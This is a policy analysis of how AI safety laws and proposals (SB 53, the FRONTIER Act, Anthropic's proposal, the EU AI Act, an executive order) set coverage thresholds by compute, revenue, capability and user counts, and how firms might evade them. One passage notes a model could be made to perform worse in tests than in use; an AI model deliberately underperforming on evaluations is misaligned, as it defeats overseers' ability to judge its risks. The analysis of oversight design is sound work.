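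Seven weeks later, the same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses a different test. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets no minimum revenue for a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. It is "very large" if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. The bill gives the compute threshold as "10✖26", evidently a typing error, since the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives it as 10^26.

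The duties increase with each tier. A large developer must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. For a very large developer, a licensed outside organization also assesses whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts about five companies in the top tier.

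Averaged over three years, the bill's revenue condition for a large developer is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's figure, and its spending condition is about $333 million a year, a third of what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. The bill therefore covers much younger companies than SB 53 does, if they spend enough.

The bill also applies its thresholds on the first day of every month, which shortens the delay. A new lab would become a large developer on the first day of its eleventh month if it spent $100 million a month, earned more than $50 million in its first ten months and had started training a large enough model. Once the law had been in force for a year, such a lab would have 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor. The three-year window also stops a developer from leaving the tier by cutting its budget for a single year.

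The House bill's definition of spending includes money that a developer pays or owes for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the developer treats the cost in its accounts or tax returns. A company therefore cannot lower its total by recording chips as an asset and spreading their cost over several years. Because security and evaluation count, a lab that had spent $950 million could cross the threshold by adding $60 million of safety testing. Labs spend little on this work compared with the rest of their budgets, so this problem probably matters only to a lab very near the threshold, but exempting the work would weaken the law very little.

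Anthropic's June 2026 proposal has a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer needs to meet only one of the proposal's two financial tests, either more than $500 million in revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research.

AI revenue is a narrower measure than the gross revenue used in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales would pass California's revenue test however little it earned from AI, so training one sufficiently large model would make it a large frontier developer. Anthropic's version would not cover the chain unless it also had a large AI business or research budget. Gross revenue is cruder, but AI revenue is much more open to dispute. If a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the subscription price by $5, its AI revenue could be the extra $5, the whole subscription or something in between.

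The low compute threshold drew criticism when an Anthropic draft bill leaked in October. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Revenue and spending tests like those in the June proposal would resolve much of this objection, since few startups have $500 million in AI revenue or a billion-dollar research budget.

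Safety advocates criticized the draft for the opposite reason. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A bill with a low compute threshold can still require little of the companies it covers.

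### Three developers under each rule

The table applies these tests to three invented developers. The research lab spent its $3 billion in the past year. The startup spent about $400 million each year. The table treats the tests in Anthropic's proposal as annual. A "yes" means the developer would have the duties of a large developer or, in the EU, those of a developer whose model poses systemic risk.

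| Rule | Research lab: no revenue, $3 billion in spending, 2 × 10^26 model | Commercial firm: $2 billion in AI revenue, 5 × 10^25 model | Startup: $80 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over 36 months, 1.5 × 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE: over 10^26 and over $500 million in revenue | No | No | No |
| RAISE as first passed: over 10^26 and over $100 million in compute costs | Yes | No | Yes |
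| FRONTIER Act, July text: over 10^26, over $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion in spending | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act with "or" in place of "and" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposal: 10^25, and over $500 million in AI revenue **or** over $1 billion in spending | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's proposal with "and" in place of "or" | No | Only if it spends over $1 billion | No |
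| Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion in spending | Yes | Only if it spends over $1 billion | No |
| EU AI Act: over 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three counts as large under SB 53 or the amended RAISE. The research lab and the startup would still have California's lighter duties, but the commercial firm would have none. The original RAISE would have covered both labs, whose models would have cost roughly $220 million and $165 million in compute at $2 per chip-hour.

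The commercial firm escapes every American law and the FRONTIER Act because its model is too small, however much revenue it earns. A revenue or spending test added to a compute threshold can only remove developers from coverage, so it cannot bring in a company whose small models are unusually capable. Covering such a company would require lowering or removing the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to measure companies mainly to bring this kind of developer into coverage.

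The FRONTIER Act covers the startup because it counts three years of spending. Anthropic's proposal does not, because it counts only one. The startup would qualify under both if Anthropic's $1 billion threshold also applied to spending over 36 months.

One real example of such a research lab is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system, and by April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion and had no product. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the gap in revenue-only tests the "Ilya loophole". If Safe Superintelligence trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before it made any sales, it would not be a large developer under SB 53, however much it had spent.

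### When "and" becomes "or"

The July text of the FRONTIER Act leaves this loophole open because it joins the spending test to a revenue test with "and." A lab with no revenue is not a large developer even if it spends $20 billion. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover such a lab.

The choice between "and" and "or" also affects how easily a company can evade the rule. With "and", a developer escapes by keeping either figure at or below its threshold, whichever is cheaper. A lab that has spent $3 billion over 36 months and earned $55 million could turn away $5 million of business, equal to less than 0.2% of its spending. Its revenue would then be exactly $50 million, which does not exceed the threshold. With "or", it would also have to cut its spending by more than $2 billion, which would probably mean giving up frontier research.

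Revenue is also much easier to postpone than spending. A lab funded by investors can keep its best model for internal use and delay selling it, and would lose little if it had planned to do so anyway. A lab that delays spending risks falling behind its rivals.

But "or" would bring in too many companies if the revenue figure stayed at $50 million. Almost any established business that trained a model above 10^26 operations would then count as large, and many more businesses will be able to afford to train such models as prices fall. Anthropic can use "or" with less risk of covering too many companies because its revenue figure is much higher and counts only AI sales.

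A simpler fix would be to delete the revenue condition from the FRONTIER Act's middle tier and keep the $1 billion spending condition. The spending condition already excludes small firms, so the revenue condition exempts only developers that have spent at least $1 billion and earned very little, such as a well-funded research lab or a nonprofit with a wealthy donor. Their lack of customers may make some harms less likely, since fewer people can misuse a model that is available only inside the organization, but it doesn't prevent theft of the model or a loss of control during testing.

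### The bills of December 2026

Congress received stronger bills in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, and Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

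The comparison concentrates on these powers and gives no compute, revenue or spending figure for any of the bills, so the July figures may not have survived Trahan's revision. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the SAFE AI Act's outline in November, described the companies the bill would regulate only as "frontier labs". Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by its capability rather than by a fixed compute threshold, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

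The definitions matter more in these bills because the duties are heavier. MONITOR would require a covered developer to get a license before releasing a model. SAFE would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use, and would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how much the developer puts into building them. The revised FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers, since it sets no binding federal safety standards.

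Heavier duties give companies a stronger reason to stay below the threshold. The company in the earlier bunching example needed $30 million in extra revenue to make crossing it worthwhile. If a licensing delay cost the company $300 million a year, it would need $1.5 billion. Much larger firms would then have reason to hold back sales or rearrange their accounts. SAFE would also give them time to do so, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

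## Capability tests and user counts

A capability trigger covers a model based on what it can do, regardless of how much its developer spent to make it. For example, lawmakers worried about AI-assisted hacking could cover any model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test. A user-count trigger covers a service based on how many people it reaches. Capability is more closely tied to the danger than any other trigger, but it is hard to measure. Users are easier to count, though companies in the European Union have still raised many disputes over the counts.

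### How a test result would trigger coverage

The largest AI developers already apply capability thresholds to themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual procedure. A developer names a risk and decides what level of ability would call for extra scrutiny or safeguards. It then tests its models against that level and adds safeguards if a model reaches it. Every Forum member has published a framework of this kind that includes cyberattacks, although the Forum admits that thresholds for cyberattacks can be difficult to set. A legislature could base a coverage threshold on the same procedure by having a regulator choose the level and imposing legal duties on any developer whose model reaches it.

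The result of a capability test depends heavily on how many attempts the testers allow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law covers any model that solves at least half of 50 hacking tasks, and that a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If the testers allow one attempt per task, the model will solve about five, well below the threshold. If they allow ten independent attempts and count a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the chance for each task rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The model will then solve about 33 tasks, and the law will cover it. The second method seems to reflect the danger better, because a real attacker can usually try more than once, but it costs ten times as much to run.

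A model near the threshold can also escape coverage by luck. A model with a 55% chance of solving each task would solve fewer than half of them about one time in five. If its developer could run the test three times, with new tasks each time, and submit the lowest score, the model would escape coverage about half the time. A law would therefore have to fix the number of attempts and state which result counts.

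In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that AI systems have no fixed upper limit on their capabilities. A model that looks unremarkable when tested alone could become a powerful hacking tool once somebody connects it to other software and lets it act by itself. Nguyen would therefore assess the whole system, including the data and software around the model. This is sensible, but customers build many of those systems after the model's release, and no regulator could test them all in advance.

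The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing an AI regulator adds that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer separate them. Test results seldom include a margin of error, and a certificate issued on one day provides little information about a model that its developer keeps updating.

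### Late results and borrowed evidence

Test results also come much later than a compute estimate. By the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, the developer has paid for the training, its employees may have been using the model for weeks, and somebody could have stolen it. Testing partly trained versions would help, though abilities can still appear during fine-tuning or when the developer adds tools.

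The developer also controls most of the evidence. Outside testers currently get access when a company allows it, one release at a time and under a nondisclosure agreement, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The company knows which prompts and tools make its model perform best, but it has little reason to share that knowledge if a high score means audits and a delayed release. It could even make a model perform worse in tests than in use. The problem would be worst if a regulator relied on the developer's own tests, because the firm that benefits from a low score would be producing it.

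A capability trigger can still be useful. A strong result is hard to dispute, since a model that breaks into the test network can plainly do so. A weak result is much less informative, because the testers may have missed something. The sensible rule would let a high score bring a model into coverage, but would not let a low score remove a model that another trigger already covers.

### The "covered frontier models" of June 2026

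The federal government adopted a capability trigger on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The agencies also had to choose the capability level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials.

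The order sets no threshold for compute, revenue or users, so a small company's model could qualify if it were good enough at hacking, and a very large model could fall outside the order if it were not. As written, the order does not count other dangers toward the designation, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

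Designation also creates no legal duty. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order expressly rules out a mandatory license for new models.

In practice, the June export controls on Anthropic gave developers reason to doubt that they can refuse. The company had previewed its Fable 5 model to the government before release, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Commerce Department nonetheless imposed the controls on June 12, after reports that users could get around the model's safeguards, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not limit access to US citizens, so it disabled the model for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration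 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this episode, followed by OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, turned the voluntary process into de facto licensing.

The episode is also an example of restrictions prompted by a finding of dangerous ability rather than a test score. Officials can act on such a finding quickly and without a benchmark, but the developer cannot know beforehand what finding would be enough to trigger restrictions.

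### Criticism of the unpublished criteria

The administration finished the framework for these reviews in August but kept it private. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. According to Axios' sources, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and many companies with less advanced systems appeared likely to fall outside it.

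"Closed-source" excludes models whose parameters anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption and noted that open models did not yet match the best American ones. That may justify leaving most of them out, but a capability test would do so anyway. The exemption matters only when an open model reaches the threshold. A review would be most useful then, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Ferren points out that researchers have already used open models to reproduce the kind of reasoning Anthropic's Mythos uses to find software flaws. Few companies would give away their best model just to avoid a 30-day review, so the exemption seems more likely to miss dangerous models than to encourage evasion.

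In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and the right urged the White House to publish its AI framework, Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Two Democratic senators then asked officials about the industry's influence on it, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

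Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, concedes a reason to classify the tests, since an adversary could use them to work out which attacks the government can detect. But smaller companies and researchers cannot learn what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Even a developer's own staff may not find out if they lack a security clearance.

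*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the trigger and classifying only the tests. American export controls have worked this way for decades. The government publishes the encryption key length or processor speed at which a product needs a license, so companies can work out their obligations, but keeps its own assessment methods secret. De Mooy thinks officials could likewise publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the decision process. A developer should be able to predict before training ends whether its model will face a review. De Mooy would also give the developer written reasons and an appeal to another authority, neither of which the order provides.

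An unpublished threshold has some merit because developers who do not know where it is cannot aim just below it. However, this framework reduces that advantage by letting developers ask whether a model qualifies while they are still working on it. A company that asked about several versions could learn roughly where the threshold was. Competitors and the public would still not know, so they could not check whether firms were bunching below it or whether the government was favoring some of them.

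*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) raises a different problem. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision.

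### The European route

The EU's systemic-risk class is also based on capability, although compute gets most of the attention. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a general-purpose model belongs in the class if suitable technical methods, including benchmarks, show that it has "high impact capabilities". The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to have them.

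The Commission can also classify a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after its scientific panel, a group of independent experts, sends it a formal warning. Annex XIII of the Act gives the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as cost, time or energy use;
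- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it;
- the number of registered end users.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* shows that the Commission must consider these criteria, but the Act gives them no weights and, apart from the 10,000 business users, no figures. A developer therefore cannot calculate whether it is covered, nor can it escape coverage by keeping one number low. If it trained an unusually capable model with 6 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could still classify the model based on its benchmark results and autonomy.

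A developer above the compute threshold can contest the presumption from the start. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the European Commission's *Article 52* lets the developer request a reassessment after six months, but the request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A developer that thinks the original decision was wrong can sue in the EU's General Court within two months.

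The most likely new reason is that other models have improved, since the standard rises with them. The federal framework's "state-of-the-art" condition rises in the same way, and the Center for American Progress calls "frontier" a moving relative benchmark for this reason. A model that could take down a regional power grid in 2026 could probably still do so in 2028 unless the grid's defenses had improved, but a relative standard would stop covering it if ten better models existed by then. An absolute standard, such as the ability to break into a specified kind of network, would keep covering that model and any others that caught up. It might eventually cover dozens of firms, but they would all have a model with the dangerous ability.

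### Compute now, capability later

Because the science is immature, Thomas would change the triggers over time. The compute threshold for membership in the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would start at 10^26 operations. The government supervisor, with expert advice from the SRO, would update that figure and eventually replace it with a capability test.

This order seems right, but it doesn't settle when the change should happen. Existing members might prefer to keep a compute threshold that a new competitor had not reached, or a capability test whose details they had helped write. A statute could limit delay by setting a date by which the supervisor must either adopt a capability test or publish its reasons for waiting.

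Replacing compute entirely would also bring back the timing problem. A safer approach would be to keep a compute threshold as one route into coverage and add capability as another. De Mooy similarly suggests treating any numerical or classified trigger as a first screen and pairing it with evaluations, incident reports and checks for important changes after training. A regulator could require testing for models above a low compute threshold and impose the heavy duties only on developers whose models exceed a capability threshold. If the compute threshold were 10^25 operations, the regulator would have to test a few dozen models instead of every model in existence. It would still miss dangerous models below 10^25 unless it could also designate them individually.

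Over-inclusion has a particular cost here. Nguyen warns that too broad a definition would exhaust the few people qualified to do the testing.

### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

Annex XIII ends with two measures of reach, and Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, allows for future thresholds based partly on how many users a model may affect. The EU has tried user-count triggers on a large scale in two laws about online platforms.

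The Digital Services Act deals mainly with illegal and harmful content. Its heaviest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society and pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

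All but the smallest platforms must count their own monthly users and publish the average at least every six months. A user is anyone who sees or otherwise engages with the service's content at least once in the month, with or without an account. The Commission can ask for an explanation of the figures and can rely on other information if it doubts them. Once it designates a service, the company has four months to comply. A designation ends only after the service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year.

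A court case over the fashion retailer Zalando shows how much can depend on who counts as a user. Zalando sells its own stock, and the Act treats it as a platform only because it also lets other sellers offer goods on its site. The site had about 83 million monthly users in the EU, but Zalando argued that only about 31 million of them counted. It calculated that number by applying the other sellers' share of sales value to the total number of users.

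The Commission designated Zalando in April 2023, and the General Court upheld the decision in September 2025. A visitor can see another seller's products without buying any, so the share of sales did not show how many people had seen them. Because Zalando could not identify which of its users had seen them, the court allowed the Commission to count all 83 million. Zalando said it would appeal.

The court held the gap in the company's records against the company, an approach that would work well for AI. For example, a developer that could not separate the compute for its general models from its other compute would have to count the total. This would give companies a reason to keep better records, whereas a rule that excluded any uncertain amount would reward poor record-keeping.

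The Commission has also lost a dispute over counting users. It charges large platforms an annual fee based partly on their user numbers, and Meta and TikTok challenged its method for calculating those numbers. A week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had put the method in the individual decisions instead of adopting it as a general rule. The court let the fees stand temporarily while the Commission corrected this.

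### ChatGPT search

The Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines but does not mention chatbots. OpenAI has therefore published user numbers only for ChatGPT search, which lets the chatbot search the web. It reported an average of about 11.2 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to October 2024, 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, and 120.4 million for the six months to September 2025. The feature's user count rose from a quarter of the threshold to more than two and a half times that level in a year.

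After OpenAI published the last figure in October 2025, the Commission said it was assessing whether to designate the service. It had not made a designation by the end of that year, even though the number was not in dispute. The scope of a designation is harder to settle. If it applied only to the search feature, the duty to assess risks might not extend to conversations in which ChatGPT answered without searching. Yet users see one product, and OpenAI's software often determines whether a search is run. A small change in that software could alter the number of people counted as search engine users without changing how many people use ChatGPT.

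### Apple's browsers and app stores

The second law, the Digital Markets Act, is a competition law that puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. It presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The service must normally have met both figures in each of the last three years, and the company that provides it must also have at least €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of at least €75 billion. Companies count their own users by a method in the law's annex and must notify the Commission within two months of reaching the thresholds.

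Because the thresholds apply to each service separately, a company can benefit from having several services instead of one. When Apple notified the Commission in 2023, it argued that Safari was three web browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs. It also argued that it ran five app stores, one each for iPhones, iPads, Macs, Apple TVs and Apple Watches. In both cases, Apple said that only the iPhone version met the thresholds.

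The Commission rejected both arguments in September 2023 and designated Safari and the App Store as single services. Under the annex, services are distinct if people use them for different purposes. On every device, people use Safari to browse the web and the App Store to get apps. Apple had also advertised the browser with the line "Same Safari. Different device," which weakened its case. Apple challenged the App Store decision in court that November.

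The European Commission treated the iPad's operating system, iPadOS, as separate from the iPhone's and accepted that it had too few end users to meet the threshold. After an investigation, it designated iPadOS anyway in April 2024, because the number of business users was eleven times the threshold, the number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to grow, and both groups found it hard to leave. The investigation took almost eight months, compared with 45 working days for a service that meets the thresholds.

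Companies can also rebut the presumption. Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service all met the thresholds, but in February 2024 the Commission accepted the companies' arguments that none of them was an important gateway.

The Digital Markets Act also has an anti-evasion clause, Article 13, which forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means in order to get around the thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does this. The words "in order to" mean that the company's purpose matters. The Commission did not have to prove anything about Apple's purpose in the Safari and App Store cases, because its definition of a single service settled the question. Apple had real technical reasons to make different versions for different devices, so a case based on intent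 would have been much weaker.

An AI law with a user threshold would need to define when products count as one, as the Digital Markets Act does. A developer could offer the same model as a chatbot, a coding tool and a search engine, each with 20 million users, and call them separate products. The Digital Markets Act's test might support the developer, because the products serve different purposes. If the danger comes from the model, the law should count everyone who uses it, whatever the product is called.

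### Why users are a poor measure of danger

User thresholds suit harms that grow with the number of users. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers providers of AI systems with more than one million monthly users or visitors and requires them to help people recognize AI-generated images, video and audio. The threshold makes sense because an image generator with a hundred users cannot mislead many people. The same reasoning might justify a user threshold for rules about children's use of chatbots or emotional dependence on them.

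User counts are a poor guide to the risk of catastrophic misuse, because one user may be enough to cause it. A model with 200 customers could help one of them attack a water system, while a homework assistant with 50 million users might be incapable of helping with such an attack. The count is also unreliable for models that other companies build on. If a bank puts a developer's model into an app with ten million customers, the developer might count one user or ten million. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot know how many people run copies on their own computers.

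User numbers become available even later than test results, because they normally start to accumulate after release. Of the two European laws, one averages user numbers over the past six months, and the other, the Digital Markets Act, usually requires a service to stay above its thresholds for three years. ChatGPT search grew tenfold in less time than that.

The largest gap is a model that its developer never releases. A company might use its most capable model only for its own research, with a few thousand employees as the only users. Like a model from a lab with no revenue, it could still be stolen or lead to a loss of control. Neither a threshold of 45 million users nor one of 10,000 would cover it. The federal framework has a similar gap despite its capability trigger. Its 30-day review comes before a planned release to partners, and Axios reported that officials encouraged companies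 to submit models as close to public release as possible. Thomas would require models for internal use to pass safety evaluations too. For that to work, the developer's duties would have to begin while the model had no outside users.

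## Splitting training across runs, stages and firms

A developer whose planned model needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations might hope to stay under a threshold of 10^26 by splitting up the training. Researchers call this compute structuring, after structuring in banking, the crime of splitting up a cash deposit so that the bank will not report it. Whether this works depends on which pieces the law counts together.

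SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's AI Act all set their compute thresholds per model, not per training run. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mentions "the original training run" without defining it, but a definition would add little because the law also counts later training. One developer therefore gains little by splitting its own training across sites or stages. However, two independent firms can build a model that passes the American threshold, possibly without either becoming a covered developer.

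### One run at several sites

The location of the chips does not affect the count. A developer that performs 3 × 10^25 operations at each of four data centers has used 1.2 × 10^26 to train its model, even if it rents each site from a different company.

Legislators could not sensibly treat training at several sites as a sign of evasion, because it is already normal. Kryś, Sharma and Egan point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data center. Firms do this mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. The largest training runs of 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use.

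Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, because one organization coordinates all the sites. In decentralized training, many participants contribute computing power without a central coordinator, so it is harder to say who the developer is. SB 53 covers a "person" who uses or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. If 200 volunteers each contributed 10^24 operations, the total would be twice the threshold, but each volunteer would have used only 1% of the threshold amount. An organizer would arguably have used all the computing power. The European Commission usually treats the coordinator of a consortium as the responsible developer, but sometimes it treats the consortium itself as the developer.

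Neither approach works for a project with no organizer. No project had reached that point by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues, though some startups were aiming for it. The startups' models were still small, with around 10 billion parameters.

### One model built in stages

SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in any later training, or other material changes, that "the developer applies" to an earlier model. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, sells it for six months and then adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning cannot restart the count by renaming the improved model. If the developer had planned both stages from the outset, the law's intention test would have covered it as soon as the first stage began.

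The FRONTIER Act's July text has nearly the same counting rule but no intention test. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training of" one. A developer partway through a single run of 2 × 10^26 operations presumably qualifies, but one that planned two separate stages could argue that it was training only a smaller model until the second stage took the model past the threshold.

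The U.S. House of Representatives text also has a drafting problem. Besides fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, it counts any other "substantial modification", defined as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Such changes may take almost no computing power, while a major change to the model's parameters might not fit the definition. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria.

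The Commission's guidelines explicitly count work that another company does on the developer's behalf, so hiring a contractor for the second stage does not help a developer stay under the threshold. SB 53 has no equivalent wording, but the result should be the same, because a developer that rents chips already pays another company to run them and is still regarded as their user.

Second, a developer that merges several models, or starts training from an existing model's parameters, has to include the compute that produced the earlier models. Merging six models that each took 2 × 10^24 operations would bring the total to at least 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. The American definitions do not mention merging. Their general wording probably covers it, but a developer could argue that "the original training run" means only one run.

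### A base model from one firm, extended by another

Suppose firm A trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its parameters. Firm B, which has no connection to A, downloads the model and adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, 20% more than the American threshold.

SB 53 does not cover A, which used less than 10^26 operations and never intended to use more. B's model seems to qualify as a frontier model, because the definition includes the original training run without specifying who carried it out. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and B used less than a third of the threshold. On the most natural reading, B's model is a frontier model with no frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a transparency report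 about it or tell the state about a serious safety incident.

But there is a reasonable argument that B might take on A's 9 × 10^25 operations along with A's parameters, because the amount B must reach comes from the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative, though it does not discuss who ran each stage. To accept this argument, however, a court would have to treat computing that A did, perhaps before B existed, as computing that B "has used".

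The FRONTIER Act's July text is more likely to cover B because it leaves out those words. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications", and the specifications again include the original run. (The bill cites a "subsection (l)" for them, which does not exist, but the reference is evidently to its twelfth definition.) The text might also cover A, which arguably "initiated the training of" what became a frontier model. A court would probably reject this reading, because it would let a stranger turn A into a regulated company without A's knowledge.

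If SB 53 counts only the training each firm did itself, two firms could each use 9.9 × 10^25 operations on the same model, almost twice the threshold in total, and neither would be covered. If it also counts the operations that earlier developers used on the model, it covers too many firms. A startup would become a frontier developer if it downloaded an open model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and spent a few thousand dollars adapting it to answer customers' questions.

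SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. In the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarized, the bill covered a model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. This threshold would have exempted the startup. The bill would not have covered B's model either, even though B used exactly that amount, because A's base model was too small to be a covered model.

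### The one-third rule

The Commission addresses this problem with a ratio. A firm that modifies another firm's model becomes its "provider", the AI Act's term for the developer responsible for a model, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission considers whether the modification took more than one third of the compute used to train the original. It chose a ratio because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute.

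One third of 9 × 10^25 is 3 × 10^25. B used exactly that amount and the test requires more, so B does not become a provider. A has the systemic-risk duties if it offers the model in the EU, because its base model was trained with nine times the EU threshold of compute. If B had used slightly more compute, it would have had to notify the Commission and manage the modified model's systemic risks, but its documentation would have had to cover only the modification.

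The result is uncertain because the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If A reports 9 × 10^25, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. One third of that is between 2.1 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25, so B's 3 × 10^25 could be above or below it.

If A keeps its figure private and B cannot estimate it, the limit for a base model in the systemic-risk class becomes one third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. B used nine times that much, so it would be a provider. Whether B has these duties can therefore depend on whether A discloses its figure.

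It can also be unclear which firm modified the model. If B fine-tunes it through an online service that A runs, A may keep control of the parameters. The Commission considers that this control may be important in deciding whether A or B made the change.

| Text | Firm A: trains the base model with 9 × 10^25 | Firm B: adds 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
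| SB 1047, 2024 version | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU guidelines | Systemic-risk duties | No duties, unless B cannot learn or estimate A's figure |

If A and B had the same owner, SB 53 would add together their revenue but not, on its wording, their compute.

The EU rule has a similar gap at a lower level. Suppose A trains its model with 9 × 10^24 operations and B adds 3 × 10^24. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold, but A never reached it, and B's addition does not exceed one third of A's compute. If three firms in turn each added 30% of A's original compute, the total would grow to 1.9 times the original without any of them exceeding the one-third limit. The Commission has some room to respond, since the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission can designate a model based on capability. But it would still have to decide which firm was the provider.

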